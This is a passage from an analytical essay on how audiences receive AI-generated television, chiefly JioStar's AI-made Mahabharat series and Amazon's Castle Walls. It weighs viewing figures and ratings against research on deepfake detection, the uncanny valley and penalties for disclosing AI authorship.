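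AI Yapım's narrower claim may still hold, because JioStar's streaming service is mainly Indian and YouTube is not a streaming service in the same sense as Prime Video. However, IANS's *AI reimagination of 'Mahabharat' to premiere on WAVES OTT on October 25* (2025) announced a worldwide premiere for an AI-generated *Mahabharat*, possibly the same one, on a service called WAVES. Whether WAVES counts as a major global platform is debatable, as is whether half an hour of television counts as "long-form".

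### *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*

*Mahabharat* is more useful evidence about audiences than *Castle Walls*, because a lot of people watched it and many of them said what they thought. It retells the Hindu epic about a war between two branches of a royal family. JioStar, a joint venture between Disney and the Indian conglomerate Reliance, made the series with Collective Media Network. JioStar (2025) announced a first instalment of 100 episodes, to stream on JioHotstar from 25 October and air on the Star Plus channel from the next day.

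The trailer met with hostility, but the series opened strongly. JioHotstar counted 6.5 million views on the first day and said the series had reached 2.1 times as many people as the platform's average title, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *JioHotstar’s AI-powered ‘Mahabharat’ breaks records with 6.5 mn views* (2025). Only one episode was out at that point, so the views probably came from several million people who chose to try an AI-made series.

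It is much less clear how many of those viewers kept watching. Moniz (2025), in *AI meets mythology*, reported 26.5 million views after just over two weeks. JioStar gave Reuters the same number for a story in April 2026, according to The Business Standard's *AI is rewiring the world’s most prolific film industry*. Viewing may have almost stopped by mid-November, but the company was more likely reusing an old figure, since even an unpopular series picks up some views in five months. Still, a company with a growing hit would normally have a newer number to offer.

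A count of views also doesn't show how much each person watched. 26.5 million views could come from 26.5 million people who each tried one episode or from 265,000 who each watched 100. Reuters noted that an earlier television version drew 200 million viewers between 1988 and 1990. The two figures are hard to compare because the older one counts people and comes from a time when Indians had very few channels, while the new one leaves out everyone who watched on Star Plus.

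Coverage of the series, and perhaps viewers' opinion of it, soured quickly. The morning after the premiere, 123telugu's *OTT* (2025) reported that viewers were impressed and praised the Hindi lip-sync. Eight days later, 123telugu described a backlash, with mixed reactions and complaints that details did not fit the period. Movie Talkies' *Hotstar's AI Mahabharat becomes a laughing stock for childish mistakes* listed stiff characters, odd facial expressions and poor lip-sync. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that by April the series had a user rating of 1.4 out of 10 on IMDb.

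That score is awful, but it doesn't measure the average viewer's opinion, because people choose whether to vote. Those who are angry about AI, or about the treatment of a sacred story, have more reason to vote than those who mildly enjoyed an episode.

Stephan Bugaj, who runs generative AI content at JioStar, acknowledged at AI on the Lot that audiences had not connected with the series as the company wanted. But he said Indian viewers "kind of don't care" how a programme is made, only whether it is good. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on his own company. He gave no data for his explanation, which is more convenient for him because JioStar can follow a weak series with a better one, while a dislike of AI would threaten his whole department.

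Bugaj may still be right that few people objected to AI in principle, but many of the complaints were about things the AI had done badly. A prince whose lips don't match his words can put off even a viewer who has no opinion on AI. JioStar's partner does not seem discouraged, because it is planning eight more AI-generated titles about Hindu deities.

Cheng's claim about quality covers whether viewers can tell generated video from filmed video, whether generated people make them uneasy, and whether they enjoy a long story made this way. A programme could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, most viewers know that Pixar films are computer-generated, and few mind. A generated face could also fool most viewers in a five-second clip but fail to hold their interest for an hour.

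### Telling generated video from filmed video

The video company Runway ran one of the larger tests, the Turing Reel, and published the results in early 2026. About 1,000 people each watched 20 short clips, some filmed and some generated by Runway's Gen-4.5 model, and judged which were which. They were right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fewer than one in ten did well enough to rule out luck, which Runway took to mean that over 90 per cent of people cannot tell the difference.

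That conclusion goes too far. To rule out luck by the usual statistical standard, a person has to get at least 15 of the 20 clips right. If everyone had the same slight ability and was right 57 per cent of the time on average, only about 8 per cent of people would score that high. The result is roughly what we would expect if nearly everybody could tell the difference a little, because a test of 20 clips is too short to show such a slight ability in any one person.

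A slight ability to recognise AI-made video also matters more in a drama than in a quiz. Suppose people recognise some clips for certain and guess the rest, getting half of their guesses right by chance. To be right 57 per cent of the time, they must recognise 14 per cent of the clips. A 15-minute episode with a cut every four seconds has 225 shots. If all of them were generated and viewers recognised 14 per cent, they would notice about 32.

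The calculation probably overstates the problem because people in an experiment are looking for fakes, while people watching television are following a story. It may also understate the problem because a viewer who notices one false face tends to start checking the others, as a reviewer of *Moses* found.

Runway sells the model it tested, but independent research on older fakes gives a similar figure. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 57 per cent for video, with a margin of error wide enough to include guessing. Many of those fakes put one person's face on another's body, which is a different task from generating a whole scene.

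People can do much better with other material. Wang and colleagues' *Video Reality Test* (2025) used ASMR videos, which are close-ups with quiet, soothing sounds, such as a knife slowly cutting soap. Human experts correctly distinguished real videos from generated ones about 81 per cent of the time. In these clips, the hand's movement, the material's response and the sound have to match closely, so a generator can get more wrong. Dialogue poses a similar problem because the lips, voice and expression have to match.

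Together, these results suggest that a short AI-made clip can now pass as real with many viewers much of the time. They don't show that AI-made video meets Cheng's stricter standard, that viewers should not notice a difference over a whole programme.

### Unease at generated people

Generated still faces passed this test some years ago. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to sort images of faces into real and generated, and they were right 48 per cent of the time. Another group rated the generated faces about 8 per cent more trustworthy than the real ones, which suggests that generated faces are not inherently eerie.

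The trouble is more likely to start when the face moves and talks, as Masahiro Mori expected. In *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice produces an uncanny valley*, Mitchell and colleagues (2011) showed 48 people short videos of a robot or a human, each with a human or synthetic voice. People found the mismatched pairs eerier than the matched ones, even when the face was real and only the voice was synthetic.

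In the same year, Tinwell and colleagues found that lifelike virtual characters seemed more uncanny when the upper face did not move properly during speech. Both studies are much older than today's video generators, so they don't show how often current models cause unease. But they help explain why viewers of *Mahabharat* complained about lip-sync and odd expressions, and they suggest what to look at in *Castle Walls*.

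Dubbing makes *Castle Walls* harder to judge. Lip movements rarely match the words perfectly in dubbed dramas, and people who watch Turkish series abroad are used to that. They might forgive a generated character for a fault they would notice in an original-language series, or blame AI for a problem that comes from the dubbing. It would be fairer to compare the series with a dubbed drama that has real actors.

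The generated people in *Moses* bothered one reviewer much more than the generated landscapes did, so whether a production is past the uncanny valley may depend on what its makers use AI to show. A producer can keep real actors in the foreground and AI-generated people small and far away. *Castle Walls* and *Mahabharat* could not do this with their lead characters, which are probably the hardest thing to generate convincingly.

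### The same work with and without an AI label

People who rate an AI series badly may dislike the series itself or the idea of using AI to make it. Researchers can separate the two by giving everyone the same work and telling only some people that AI made it. The best large experiments of this kind have used writing, not video.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans describe 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people. Participants rated the same pieces of creative writing about 6 per cent lower on average when they believed AI had produced them. The researchers tried various ways of removing the penalty and found it very persistent.

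Haverals and Martin (2025) also swapped the labels in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They gave 556 people passages by the French author Raymond Queneau and versions by the AI model GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or the wrong ones. The labels shifted preferences by about 14 percentage points towards whichever version people thought a human had written, so some people preferred GPT-4's work because they believed it was Queneau's.

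A penalty of 6 per cent is far too small to explain *Mahabharat*'s score of 1.4. If viewers would have given the series 6 out of 10 without knowing about the AI, the penalty would lower that to about 5.6. The rest of the gap must come from the quality of the series, from who chose to vote, or from a much stronger reaction to AI in video than in writing. A stronger reaction is quite possible, because viewers watch people's faces throughout and may care a good deal about whether those people exist, whereas readers of a short story never see the author.

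Labels also create an awkward choice for Amazon. Advertising its use of AI would bring the penalty from the start. Keeping quiet would avoid it for a while and make it easier to fulfil Cheng's hope that audiences won't notice a difference, but viewers who found out later might feel tricked.

### What people say and what they watch

The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, and 76 per cent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. Fifty-three per cent were not confident that they could.

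This measures how people feel about disclosure, and someone who wants a label may still watch the programme. Asking people directly whether they would watch AI shows would have a similar weakness, because the question is about AI shows in general. People choose a particular programme after seeing a trailer or hearing about it from a friend. Many will answer with the clumsy AI videos in their social media feeds in mind, and a good series might change their minds.

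The release of *Mahabharat* is a good example of the gap. People ridiculed the trailer, but the first episode then had millions of views in a day. Some of those viewers may have come to laugh, and others because they love the epic. The reactions to Amazon's cartoons are even weaker evidence. The people Creative Bloq quoted in May were judging a title, a picture and a description, because none of the series had come out.

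However, the viewing data that companies publish is not much more informative than viewers' stated attitudes. A first-day figure measures curiosity and marketing, and curiosity will fade as AI series become common. The share of people who finish an episode and start the next would be a better measure of enjoyment. Streaming services collect this information for every title but rarely publish it.

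### From clips and cartoons to drama

Success with a short clip is weak evidence that a generator can handle drama, partly because the clip leaves out the story. Suppose a woman realises that her brother is lying and hides it from him. In a five-second clip, she only has to look like a real person listening. In the drama, the audience also has to see that she knows, that she is pretending not to, and that she is still fond of him. An actor works this out from the rest of the script. A generator can produce a realistic face with the wrong feeling on it, and the clip would still pass a detection test.

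Companies can also choose which clips to show. If one attempt in ten is excellent, they can fill a promotional reel with those shots, but a series also needs ordinary shots, such as someone crossing a room, answering a question or putting down a cup. Viewers who forgive a strange-looking hand once will be less patient the twentieth time.

Cartoons avoid much of this because they simplify faces and exaggerate feelings, so viewers don't compare the characters with real people. If *Cupcake & Friends* becomes a hit, Amazon will have good evidence that families accept AI animation, but not that they would accept a realistic AI-generated detective. *Mahabharat* is an uncertain case because Moniz describes it as animated, but its critics judged the characters largely as they would judge real people.

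A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. A studio would film an episode with actors, then generate a second version with AI, using the same script and voices. It would show each viewer one version at random. It would tell half of each group that AI had made the episode and the other half that it had not, and explain the deception afterwards. The researchers could ask viewers how eerie the characters seemed and whether they had believed what they were told. The most important result would be how many chose to watch the next episode.

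If 60 per cent of people went on from the filmed version and 55 per cent from the generated one, the experiment would need about 1,500 viewers of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is a tiny number for Prime Video. Amazon could start more cheaply by publishing the share of viewers who went on to the second episode of *Castle Walls* and the same figure for an ordinary Turkish drama.
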